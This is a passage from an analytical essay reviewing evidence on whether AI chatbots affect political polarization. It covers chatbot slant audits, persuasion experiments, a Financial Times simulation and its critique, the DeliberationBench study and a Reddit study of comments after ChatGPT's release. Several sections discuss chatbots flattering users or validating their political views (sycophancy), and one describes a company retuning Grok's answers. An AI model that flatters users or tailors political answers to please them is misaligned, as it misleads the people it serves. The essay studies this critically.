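The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view. But Gemini gave both sides nearly every time under the same limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the other models did so less often. The Post also used APIs instead of the apps, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-5.5, which has since been superseded.

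The Post measured slant on policy. A model that argues for higher taxes on the wealthy takes a side without insulting people who disagree. Its effect on feelings could also differ between users, because it would agree with a Democrat and argue against a Republican. The experiments with arguing chatbots suggest that polite disagreement does little harm, though blunt disagreement may do some.

In the table, half of the answers from Arya, the right-wing social network Gab's chatbot, contained only left-leaning arguments, even though Gab says it built the model on conservative principles. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the opposite result. Of the seven chatbots it tested on two political quizzes, Arya was the most conservative on both, though it gave inconsistent responses to 42.5 percent of the questions. Brookings asked for a choice from a list and the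 Post asked for a short written answer, which may explain part of the difference. Gab may also have changed the model between the two tests.

One of the Brookings quizzes asked the chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, as on a feeling thermometer. Nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, a gap about as large as the average American partisan's. This is the clearest case of a deployed assistant expressing partisan dislike as well as a political opinion. Whether its users come to share that dislike is unknown, and many of them presumably felt it before they chose a chatbot from Gab.

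Truth Search, the chatbot on President Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its answers still scored as left-leaning on both quizzes. Brookings suggests that this is because it runs on Perplexity, a mainstream answer engine. Counting citations, as NewsGuard did, is therefore an unreliable way to judge an answer's political lean.

A company can also change its assistant's politics quickly. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The version released the next day named low birth rates instead. A change like this reaches every user at once, whereas memory shifts each user's answers slightly and in different directions.

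Demand for partisan assistants may be weaker than these products imply. Schaul describes an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford in which 10,000 Americans judged AI answers to political questions and preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party. Validating bots were popular in experiments, but those bots praised the user's own opinion in a live conversation. Both results could hold if people want even-handed information and also enjoy hearing that they are right.

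### From changed votes to changed feelings

An assistant that favours a party could try to persuade people, and there is good evidence that this can work. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that conversations with a chatbot arguing for a candidate could change people's voting preferences. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) examined what makes chatbots persuasive on political issues. Both studies are important for elections, but they mainly measured candidate preferences and policy opinions, not warmth towards the other side's supporters.

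A chatbot's influence on votes could raise or lower affective polarization. Someone it persuades to support the opposing party's candidate has probably become warmer to that party, or at least has less reason to dislike it. Someone whose existing choice it confirms might become colder towards the other candidate without thinking any worse of the neighbours who vote for him. Opinions can also change without a detectable change in feelings, as in Walter's first trial, so even a large effect on votes can't be used to infer an effect on affective polarization.

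### How suspicion weakens persuasion

Most persuasion experiments also took place before assistants had become a partisan issue. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people suspect that the assistant favors their political opponents. In three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model was instructed to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists share.

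Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen and another quarter read that AI companies try to correct biases, with no direction specified. The other half read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. For half of this group, the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

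| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 |
| Warning of bias against the person's party | 0.93 |
| The same warning with the photograph | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40) and cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more, as people often do when they are defending their side. But suspicion is only a partial defence, because they still moved more than two-thirds as much as people who saw no warning.

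The warning worked about equally well on people who strongly distrusted the opposing party and on those who didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured that distrust to see whether it changed the warning's effect. The outcomes they report concern the misconception, the conversation and AI itself, so their experiment doesn't show whether arguing with a supposedly hostile AI makes people dislike the other party more.

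It does suggest that an openly partisan assistant would have trouble persuading opponents. It could still influence people on its own side, who have no such reason to be suspicious. The same suspicion would make it harder for an even-handed assistant to correct false beliefs about the other party's voters. Suspicion may already be having this effect among Republicans, who were more likely than Democrats to consider ChatGPT biased against them even without a warning. People who saw the stronger warning were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). If they switched to an assistant that shares their politics, they would hear fewer challenges to their opinions and more support for them, but no experiment has followed people who make that switch.

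## Ordinary assistants with no instruction to persuade or reconcile

Most people who ask an assistant about politics haven't told it to argue with them, flatter them or speak for a party. Several writers think that assistants moderate political opinion by default, whoever built them. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, reports that the philosopher Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising force" because they return influence to experts after social media shifted it to the public. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls them converging media, meaning they bring people's pictures of reality closer together, as network television once did.

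Matthews gives the example of an immigration agent who shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. People on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and it answered that she hadn't, which displeased many conservatives on the site. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Companies train their models on much the same text, so two people who ask the same short question will usually get similar accounts of events. Answers are less alike when people have given an assistant a lot of context. Matthews names sycophancy as the main reason to doubt the theory.

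### The Financial Times analysis

The best-known evidence for the claim appeared in the Financial Times in March 2026. The data journalist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, compared chatbots' answers with tens of thousands of survey responses from Americans. The method, as Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, and a critic in UnHerd (2026) describe it, had four steps:

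1. Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of American opinion.
2. A language model played the part of users and discussed each topic several times with each chatbot. Half of these simulated users had no stated politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans.
3. Figures from the polling company YouGov on which partisans prefer which chatbot determined who talked to what.
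4. To estimate where each user would end up, Burn-Murdoch averaged the user's opening position with the chatbot's, giving the user's a weight of 80 percent and the chatbot's 20 percent.

On average, Grok moved users towards the centre-right, which shifted most people to the right but hardline conservatives towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all moved users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which shifted most people slightly left and people on the far left towards the centre. Even when the chatbots had information about users' politics, hardliners on both sides became more moderate on average. The chatbots also almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the public as a whole.

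Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots' replies to simulated users with survey answers that real people had given without a chatbot's help. The analysis is therefore evidence about how chatbots' positions compare with the public's. Burn-Murdoch calculated the movement of opinion and did not measure anyone's views after a conversation with a chatbot.

Other evidence broadly supports the finding that most chatbots avoid the extremes. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study conducted before this autumn's Swedish election. Six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Five of them were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party, while Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. The Washington Post's test of very short answers found far more one-sided arguments,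 mostly left-leaning. The result therefore depends on the task, and probably also on where a country's political centre lies.

### A formula that favours moderation

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, wrote the critique in UnHerd. The main target is the last step of the method:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Suppose 0 is the far left, 10 is the far right, and a chatbot gives everyone an answer at 4. The formula moves each user a fifth of the way toward that answer, so a user who starts at 0 moves to 0.8, a user who starts at 10 moves to 8.8, and the distance between them falls from 10 points to 8. Under this formula, any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer shrinks disagreement by a fifth, whatever the answer is and whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

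Rosen-Birch points out that the 20 percent figure has little support. Burn-Murdoch based it on the study of AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the models in that study were instructed to persuade people, and its results don't imply that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. One possible reply is that a smaller weight would reduce the effect without reversing it. At 5 percent, the two users would still end up 9.5 points apart instead of 10. This answers the objection about size but still assumes that people move towards the chatbot.

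The objection about sycophancy is harder to answer. Rosen-Birch is unfair to accuse Burn-Murdoch of ignoring it, because half of the simulated users had personas so that the chatbots could adapt to them. But the formula averages the user's position with the chatbot's, which limits how much harm sycophancy can do in the simulation. If the chatbot answers at 2 for the user on the far left and at 7 for the one on the far right, they still end up closer together, at 0.4 and 9.4. If it agrees with each of them completely, neither moves. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, however, people became more extreme after talking to a bot that validated their views. Averaging can't reproduce that result unless the chatbot takes a more extreme position than the user.

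Rosen-Birch also doubts that a conversation between two language models can show how a person would react, since models tend to be agreeable. *AI Pandering* has the same problem because it used a model to play partisans. It reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that assistants usually shift to the user's view. The two analyses gave their simulated users different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Neither can show what a real partisan would have believed afterwards.

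The From Arse to Elbow blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) questions the survey scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the scale's far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the "moderation" on the left consists of moving ordinary Democrats to the right. The objection doesn't affect the finding on conspiracy theories, since a chatbot can reject a false claim about vaccines regardless of where the political centre is.

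### Accuracy and attention

Burn-Murdoch's argument also rests on economics. Social platforms gain when people keep watching, so sensational posts do well. AI companies compete to offer accurate tools, and they may face legal liability for harmful content. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) adds that AI companies' most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers and bankers have no use for a model that gets facts wrong. On this view, people who ask about politics benefit from accuracy that business customers pay for.

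In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel think economic incentives push the other way, toward more polarization. They argue that social media companies polarized people without setting out to. The companies made money from advertising, which depended on how long people stayed on the platform, and posts about moral outrage and conflict between groups held their attention. Users whose angry posts earned likes learned to write more of them. The loudest voices became so prominent that Americans came to think their fellow citizens were more hostile than they were.

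Brady and Finkel think chatbot companies are beginning to face the same incentive. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and by February it was showing ads to hundreds of millions of people on the free version. Within six weeks, annualized revenue from the ads had passed $100 million. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger lies in many small design decisions that favour whatever brings people back. They expect these decisions to lead to more flattery and more validation of political grievances, until users are "further convinced of the idiocy and turpitude" of people who disagree.

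That last step, the claim about affective polarization, is the least tested part of the argument. The evidence on the earlier steps is mixed. People enjoy validation, but Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that more flattery wouldn't make assistants more popular, and hostile posts drew no extra engagement in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. Private chats also lack one of the mechanisms that Brady and Finkel describe, because there is no audience to reward an angry message with likes.

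Advertising alone can't be the explanation either. Brady and Finkel mention that broadcast television also sold viewers' attention, yet Matthews uses network television as the main example of a medium that brought opinion together. With only three American networks, each had little to gain from being different, so they converged on a similar approach. Assistants resemble those networks in that a few companies serve most users, but an assistant can try to please each person separately, while a network had to show everyone the same programme. Personalization is therefore a concern as well as advertising, though the Princeton audit found that it shifted the slant of ChatGPT's answers only slightly.

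The economic argument for accuracy is similarly incomplete. A company that needs its model to be right about contract law could still make its free version more agreeable about politics, where customers can't easily check the answers and lawsuits are unlikely. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee warmer feelings toward the other party, since an assistant can select true stories that suit an angry user.

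Brady and Finkel also point out that the most encouraging experiments on chatbots and political opinion used bots whose designers had told them to challenge people, so those results don't show what an ordinary assistant does.

### Consensus and groupthink

Some critics accept that assistants bring opinion together but dislike this effect. In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, the historian Mihm (2026) compares a chatbot to Walter Cronkite, the CBS newsreader who ended broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". Because a language model produces likely continuations of text, Mihm expects its answers to drift towards conventional wisdom and away from minority views, which could lead to a new kind of groupthink.

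Television shows the harm that presenting a consensus as neutral can do. In the mid-1960s, about nine in ten American sets in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of the three network newscasts, which relied heavily on officials. Matthews recalls that in 1961, CBS dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, the same opinion was acceptable on air. A medium that presented the consensus of 1961 as neutral would have made the country look calmer while leaving out people with a just complaint, much as Kreiss and McGregor warn. From Arse to Elbow argues more generally that some of today's fringe opinions will probably turn out to be right.

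Williams, quoted in the same blog, replies that assistants have real biases but still give much more reliable information than most of the media and other sources people actually use. This is a good argument for asking assistants factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. It is weaker for questions of value, such as how much to tax the rich, where there may be no expert answer to converge on. AI mediators that write statements for groups raise the same worry about minority views, but group members can at least object to the draft.

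The best available test found no sign that people's opinions become more alike after they talk to an assistant, which is another assumption behind the groupthink worry.

### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

That test is *DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx. They had real people discuss policy with ordinary assistants and compared the changes in their opinions with those in earlier deliberative polls.

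The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Participants read about the issue, discuss it in groups and attend sessions with experts. They answer the same questions before and after this process, so organizers can measure how much opinions changed. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

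The researchers chose this process as a standard because people can accept it without agreeing on the right policy. A conservative and a socialist might disagree about whether an assistant should move people towards a wealth tax but still accept that reading balanced material and hearing from opponents is a fair way to change one's mind. Participants also learn about the issue, and they change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept.

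The polls have their own weaknesses, since somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and the results go out of date. An assistant could also do better than a poll, for instance by giving people information that the organizers left out, and would then look worse when judged against the poll.

### Ten minutes with an ordinary assistant

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and used 65 proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the twelve topics were political, such as taxes, benefits, climate policy and voting rules. The other half concerned how chatbots should behave, for example how human they should seem.

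Each person rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10 and then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed the proposals' topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposals again. For the political conversations, the system prompt's only instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

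The conversations differed somewhat from everyday use. Participants started with a ready-made message, which they could edit, asking the assistant to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. Someone who types "what's in the tax bill?" may get a drier answer. Participants sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes, and 72 percent called the conversation enjoyable.

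Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the polls. The link was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the group that talked about travel, so answering the questions twice or chatting with an AI doesn't explain it. About 44 percent of people who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views on it.

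The assistants didn't bring the parties together, however.

| Change on the political questions (0–10 scale) | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 (p = 0.02) | +0.03 (p = 0.71) |
| Spread of all opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The polls narrowed the gap between the parties by about a third of a point, and the AI conversations left it unchanged. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the p-values compare each change with zero, not the two changes with each other. Still, these figures don't support the idea that a conversation with an ordinary assistant brings Democrats and Republicans closer together on policy.

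The spread of opinion rose significantly compared with people's own earlier answers, but the rise narrowly missed significance when compared with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice. The travel group, which served as the control, was also only a quarter of the sample, which makes that comparison imprecise. The result neither shows that assistants push people apart nor rules it out, but it does count against the prediction in the Financial Times that they pull everyone towards the middle.

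### Little difference between the models

The researchers expected that different assistants might influence people differently, but found a significant overall difference on only one of the twelve topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01). Across twelve tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11 percent of the time. People's impressions of the assistants varied much more. They rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, yet the two had similar effects on opinion.

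This seems to contradict Burn-Murdoch's finding that Grok pulls people to the right while the others pull them to the left. Two features of the experiment may explain why. It averaged only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between models. It also left out immigration, because the facts had changed since the last poll, and migration is one of the issues on which Chalmers University of Technology found Grok most distinctive. All six models have since been superseded, and a company can change its assistant's politics overnight, as Grok's history shows.

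### How average opinion can move while the parties stay apart

An average can rise by the same amount whether one party moves a lot or both move a little. In an invented example, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal to build nuclear power stations from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
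| After a deliberative poll | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 1 |
| After talking to an assistant | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 3 |

Overall support rises by one point in both cases. In the poll, Democrats become more supportive after hearing arguments that were new to them, while Republicans, who already knew those arguments, don't change their views. With the assistant, everyone hears a few good arguments for nuclear power and becomes slightly more supportive. A benchmark that measures only average support would not distinguish the two cases.

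The spread of opinion can even grow while the distance between the party averages stays the same. Suppose there are only two Democrats, one at 3 and the other at 5. If the first doesn't move and the second moves to 7, their average rises from 4 to 5, as in the table, but they are now 4 points apart instead of 2.

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy may explain why the assistants didn't narrow the gap, since people with opposing politics are less likely to tell each other what they want to hear. A simpler possible explanation is that the conversations were short and involved nobody from the other side. In a deliberative poll, a Democrat has to respond to a Republican's reasons for opposing a tax. Someone exploring her own views with an assistant may never ask about those reasons, and even an honest assistant may not bring them up.

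### Opinions about policy and feelings about people

None of this establishes how ordinary assistants affect partisan animosity. Burn-Murdoch's simulated users had no feelings to measure. *DeliberationBench* surveyed real people about proposals but did not measure how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party. Those feelings could grow warmer or colder even if the gap on policy stayed the same. Fishkin and colleagues found that deliberation also reduced animosity, but a chat with an assistant lacks the personal contact that may explain their result.

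An assistant's effect also depends on what it replaces. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to research political topics with a chatbot or an ordinary web search, and knowledge increased about equally in both groups. Someone who switches from searching to asking an assistant may therefore learn about as much as before. Burn-Murdoch and Matthews mostly have in mind people who switch from scrolling through angry posts. That switch could reduce hostility simply because they see fewer insults, but nobody has yet tested this in an experiment that measures hostility with a feeling thermometer.

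## Political discussion on Reddit after ChatGPT's release

Assistants can also affect people who never use them, because users post text that an assistant wrote or polished. The largest study of this is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared millions of comments on r/politics, Reddit's biggest political forum, from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They report that comments moved further towards each commenter's own side and became less hostile. The political shift is probably an artefact of how the researchers sorted commenters. The fall in hostility looks real, but it is small and may have had causes other than ChatGPT.

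### Scoring seven million comments

The sample contains 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, all of whom had commented in the forum between June and December 2021. The researchers compared the three months before the release with the three months after it. To remove any seasonal pattern, they then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

effect = change after 30 November 2022 − change after 30 November 2021

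The study measured political slant using phrases that one party favoured in the 2021 Congressional Record, such as "gun violence" and "voting rights act" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices" for Republicans. It scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), then classified commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average score from June to December 2021.

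The method suits Reddit less well than it suits politicians, who choose their words carefully. Republicans in Congress, for example, say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". On Reddit, at least half of the comments score exactly 0, and "federal income tax" is on both parties' lists. A Democrat who complains about voter ID laws scores as a conservative. Such errors may be why the method attributes 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning authors and only 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, in a forum with a left-wing reputation. The researchers also compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers of political text, none of which accounted for more than 0.1 percent of the variation in slant.

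Separate classifiers scored hostility and toxicity. Such classifiers typically learn from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, then identify similar language elsewhere. They catch insults more easily than polite contempt, such as "I wouldn't expect a Republican to follow the argument," which contains no rude words. Rude words can also appear in friendly comments, such as "damn right."

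### Small changes that sound large

| Measure | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Standard deviation of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | 0.035 |
| Hostility | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
| Toxicity | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

The standardized effects are about 0.08 for slant, 0.03 for hostility and less than 0.01 for toxicity. The toxicity results are significant only at the 10 percent level.

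Wang and colleagues describe the changes more dramatically. They say the shift in slant would move a median comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side, and the fall in toxicity would move one from the median to the 20th percentile. These changes in rank are possible only because so many comments have nearly the same score. Median toxicity is 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fall of 0.002 moves a comment past many others without making it noticeably nicer.

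The shift in slant was about four times as large among less active users, roughly those with 20 or fewer comments in the second half of 2021, as among more active ones. Hostility fell mainly among the more active users, by 0.004 to 0.005, compared with about 0.0015 among the rest.

### Replies that echo the post

The researchers propose that sycophancy explains the shift in slant. They paired each reply with the post or comment it answered and sorted the replies into human-written and AI-assisted. The AI-assisted replies moved further towards the slant of whatever they answered, regardless of the user's own leaning. This makes a liberal's reply more liberal when it answers another liberal and more moderate when it answers a conservative. The researchers conclude that the reinforcement among allies outweighed the moderation between opponents.

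But a score based on phrases can't distinguish agreeing with a view from repeating its wording. If someone asks ChatGPT to answer a post about voter ID laws, the reply will probably use that phrase and so score as conservative, even if it argues against the laws.

Hostility also fell in comments that the researchers classed as human-written. The researchers suggest that AI-assisted comments made the forum calmer and that people adapted their own language in response. This would explain why hostility fell most among active authors, whose writing showed little sign of AI. The explanation is plausible because people who chatted with Hruschka and Appel's courteous bot also wrote more courteously. However, it depends on knowing which comments people wrote.

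### Guessing which comments AI wrote

Nobody recorded who used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues inferred its use from the text of the comments. AI-written comments tend to be longer, contain more passive verbs and have lower perplexity, which means a language model can predict the next word more easily. The researchers' main measure was the probability that a person wrote a comment, as estimated by an OpenAI detector.

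The paper gives an example in which AI use is certain. During the Republicans' fight over electing a Speaker of the House, one user posted what they called "ChatGPT's take". The detector gave it a 13 percent probability of being human, only slightly below the median of 16.5 percent for all comments, so it barely distinguished this post from a typical comment.

An earlier version of the paper classed every comment below 30 percent as written by ChatGPT. That cut-off would include more than half of all comments, even though three-quarters of the months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The August revision describes the cut-off as the 30th percentile, which by definition labels 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted.

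The detector appears to be one that OpenAI built in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a much older model. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it on newer models' output in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, it classified only 61.5 percent of texts correctly, compared with 97.9 percent for the best detector. Detection is also less reliable on short comments. OpenAI recommends at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 200 words (Chambers and Kelley, 2026, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*), but the average r/politics comment in the sample has 34 words.

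Better detectors find far less AI text on Reddit. Sun and colleagues estimate that the share of comments their detector flagged rose from about 1.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 2.9 percent in February 2023. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports a peak of 1.28 percent in r/politics, in September 2023. That figure is deliberately conservative, because it counts only long comments that the detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. Slightly lowering the required certainty doubled the estimate for Reddit as a whole. If the r/politics figure also doubled, AI text would still be rare there.

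These figures limit how much of the change AI-written comments could have caused directly. If their share rose by 1.6 percentage points and they alone reduced average hostility by 0.004, each would have to score about 0.25, or two standard deviations, lower than the comment it replaced (0.004 ÷ 0.016). For slant, the same calculation gives more than five standard deviations.

Nearly all of any effect on hostility would therefore have to come from people imitating a small number of AI comments within three months. La Cava and colleagues offer some support for this. In discussion forums, the comments they identified as machine-written expressed less conflict than human ones, and in r/politics they attracted more upvotes during two months of the 2024 campaign. A few popular comments might influence many readers, but nobody has shown that this happened in the winter of 2022.

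### A shift that happened the year before

The change in slant has a more basic problem. Summing the study's regression coefficients, including those from a test on the previous year, gives the change in slant after 30 November for each of three successive winters. Negative numbers mean a move to the left.

| Winter | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
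| 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT released) | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

Political discussion on Reddit barely changed when ChatGPT came out. The polarization that Wang and colleagues report comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the centre. They acknowledge that their result is a deviation from that year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. But they treat the pattern as seasonal, even though it appears in only one of the three winters.

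Regression to the mean probably explains the apparent shift. Suppose a woman with no particular leaning writes four comments in the autumn of 2021. One mentions gas prices and scores 0.04, and the others score 0. Her average is 0.01, so the researchers class her as conservative-leaning. Her winter comments probably won't contain a listed phrase, so her average falls to 0. A year later, it is 0 both before and after 30 November. The formula subtracts the 2021 change from the 2022 change, giving 0 − (−0.01) = +0.01, so she seems to have become more conservative when ChatGPT appeared.

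This happens because the period used to classify authors overlaps the "before" months of the comparison year. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* describes a similar bias that can arise when researchers match groups on their earlier results. Classifying authors by their comments from 2020 would largely avoid the problem.

Regression to the mean also fits the details. It should be strongest among people with few comments, whose averages depend most on chance, and among people with extreme scores, and the study found the largest shifts in these groups. The weekly estimates jump immediately after ChatGPT's release, but an artefact would produce a jump at the same point in the calendar, because the classification period ended on 1 December 2021.

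The evidence that less active authors took up ChatGPT has the same weakness, because it depends on the comparison with the previous year. Relative to the previous year's change, their comments became about three words longer and scored slightly less human on the detector. Within the winter of 2022–23, the length of their comments changed by less than 0.2 words, and they scored slightly more human.

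Wang and colleagues ran falsification tests using false release dates for ChatGPT. A sound method should give an effect close to zero for these dates. When they moved the release back a year, they found shifts of +0.0033 among liberal-leaning authors and −0.0030 among conservative-leaning ones, as large as the main result but in the opposite direction. They take this as evidence that Reddit wasn't already polarizing, but it is better evidence that their method can produce an effect of this size without ChatGPT.

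Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. Posts in forums for idle curiosity fell by 18 percent relative to hobby forums after ChatGPT's release, but tests at 66 earlier dates showed that the curiosity forums had already been shrinking at that rate. They recommend comparing forums over the same months, because comparing with the previous year can make an existing trend look like an effect of AI.

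### The midterms and other causes of calmer comments

The finding that hostility fell doesn't have the same flaw, because the researchers didn't sort authors by how hostile they were. Hostility barely changed after November 2021 and fell by about 0.004 after November 2022. The cause of the fall is unclear.

The midterm elections are an obvious alternative explanation for the calmer comments. The "before" period in 2022 included about ten weeks of campaigning and the vote on 8 November, while the same period in 2021 had no national election. Tempers may have cooled when the campaign ended. In a test of the election date, both groups' comments moved slightly to the left, not apart. But the published falsification tests cover only slant, so they don't rule out the election as the reason for the drop in hostility. It would help to check whether hostility began to fall on 8 November or on 30 November,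 when ChatGPT was released, and what happened after the 2018 midterms.

Moderation could also have contributed. According to research cited by La Cava and colleagues, Reddit's moderators and administrators introduced new rules soon after ChatGPT's release. If moderators of r/politics also began removing abusive comments more quickly, the remaining discussion would look more civil even if people wrote the same things as before.

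Changes in who posts are a weaker explanation. New arrivals can't account for the result, because everyone in the sample had commented in 2021. The analysis also compares authors with themselves, so the departure of people who were always rude wouldn't produce it. But the same people may have chosen different discussions. Active authors wrote two or three fewer comments a month after November 2022. If they mainly skipped heated arguments about the election, their average comment would become milder without any change in their temper or help from AI.

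### Polite comments and warm feelings

Even if ChatGPT did make r/politics more civil, that wouldn't show that affective polarization fell, because people can become a little politer to everyone without changing how they feel about one party compared with the other. Hostility fell about equally towards allies and opponents. Among conservative-leaning authors, it fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and 0.0055 in replies to liberals.

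Toxicity also reflects temperament. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The Social Media Discourse of Engaged Partisans Is Toxic*, found that politically engaged Reddit users were more toxic even when politics was irrelevant. PsyPost's *Politically engaged redditors tend to be more toxic even in non-political subreddits* reports that people who posted toxic comments in partisan forums also tended to do so in nonpartisan ones. A user's toxic comments about a political party may therefore not reflect a particular dislike of that party.

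Scores for anger, fear, sadness and surprise in the r/politics comments hardly changed while hostility fell. This is more consistent with a change in manners than a change in mood, although these scores have the same limits as other text-based measures. Wang and colleagues caution that comments can't show whether users became less hostile people, since someone can ask ChatGPT to soften a furious reply and still be just as angry.

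Readers of that calmer version might still benefit, as partners did in the gun-law conversations. A survey would therefore need to include readers, many of whom leave no text to analyse because they never comment.

Researchers could test whether the tone of comments reflects feelings towards the parties by asking the forum's users to rate both parties on a feeling thermometer, then repeating the survey some months later. With permission, they could link the answers to each person's comments and record of AI use. If people whose comments became less hostile also became warmer towards the other party, the text scores would be a more credible measure of affective polarization. To find out whether AI caused the change, the researchers would also have to offer a writing assistant to a random half of the users and survey the people who read their replies.

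## What the effects could add up to in a population

Experiments measure how much a conversation changes the people who have it. The simplest way to get from there to a whole population is to multiply three numbers:

average change in the population = share of people reached × immediate effect × retention

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains later. Lira Luttges and colleagues provide two of the three numbers, the immediate effect and retention. In their study of both parties, people warmed to the other party by 4.3 points after chatting with a bot that spoke as one of its supporters. In their one-week follow-up, the standardized effect was about 11 percent of its immediate size (0.05 ÷ 0.46).

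Reach is harder to estimate. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts it at 8 percent of American adults, based on an October survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cites that figure alongside one of 40 percent from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

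| Average change in warmth towards the other party | 8 percent reached | 40 percent reached |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.34 points | 1.72 points |
| A week later | 0.04 points | 0.19 points |

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) puts the growth of partisan animosity in the United States at 21.9 points between 1978 and 2016, or about 0.6 points a year. If the conversation reached 40 percent of the population, it would undo three years of that growth on the day, and the effect remaining a week later would undo four months of it. If it reached 8 percent, the effect remaining a week later would undo about three weeks of growth.

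### Weak points in the calculation

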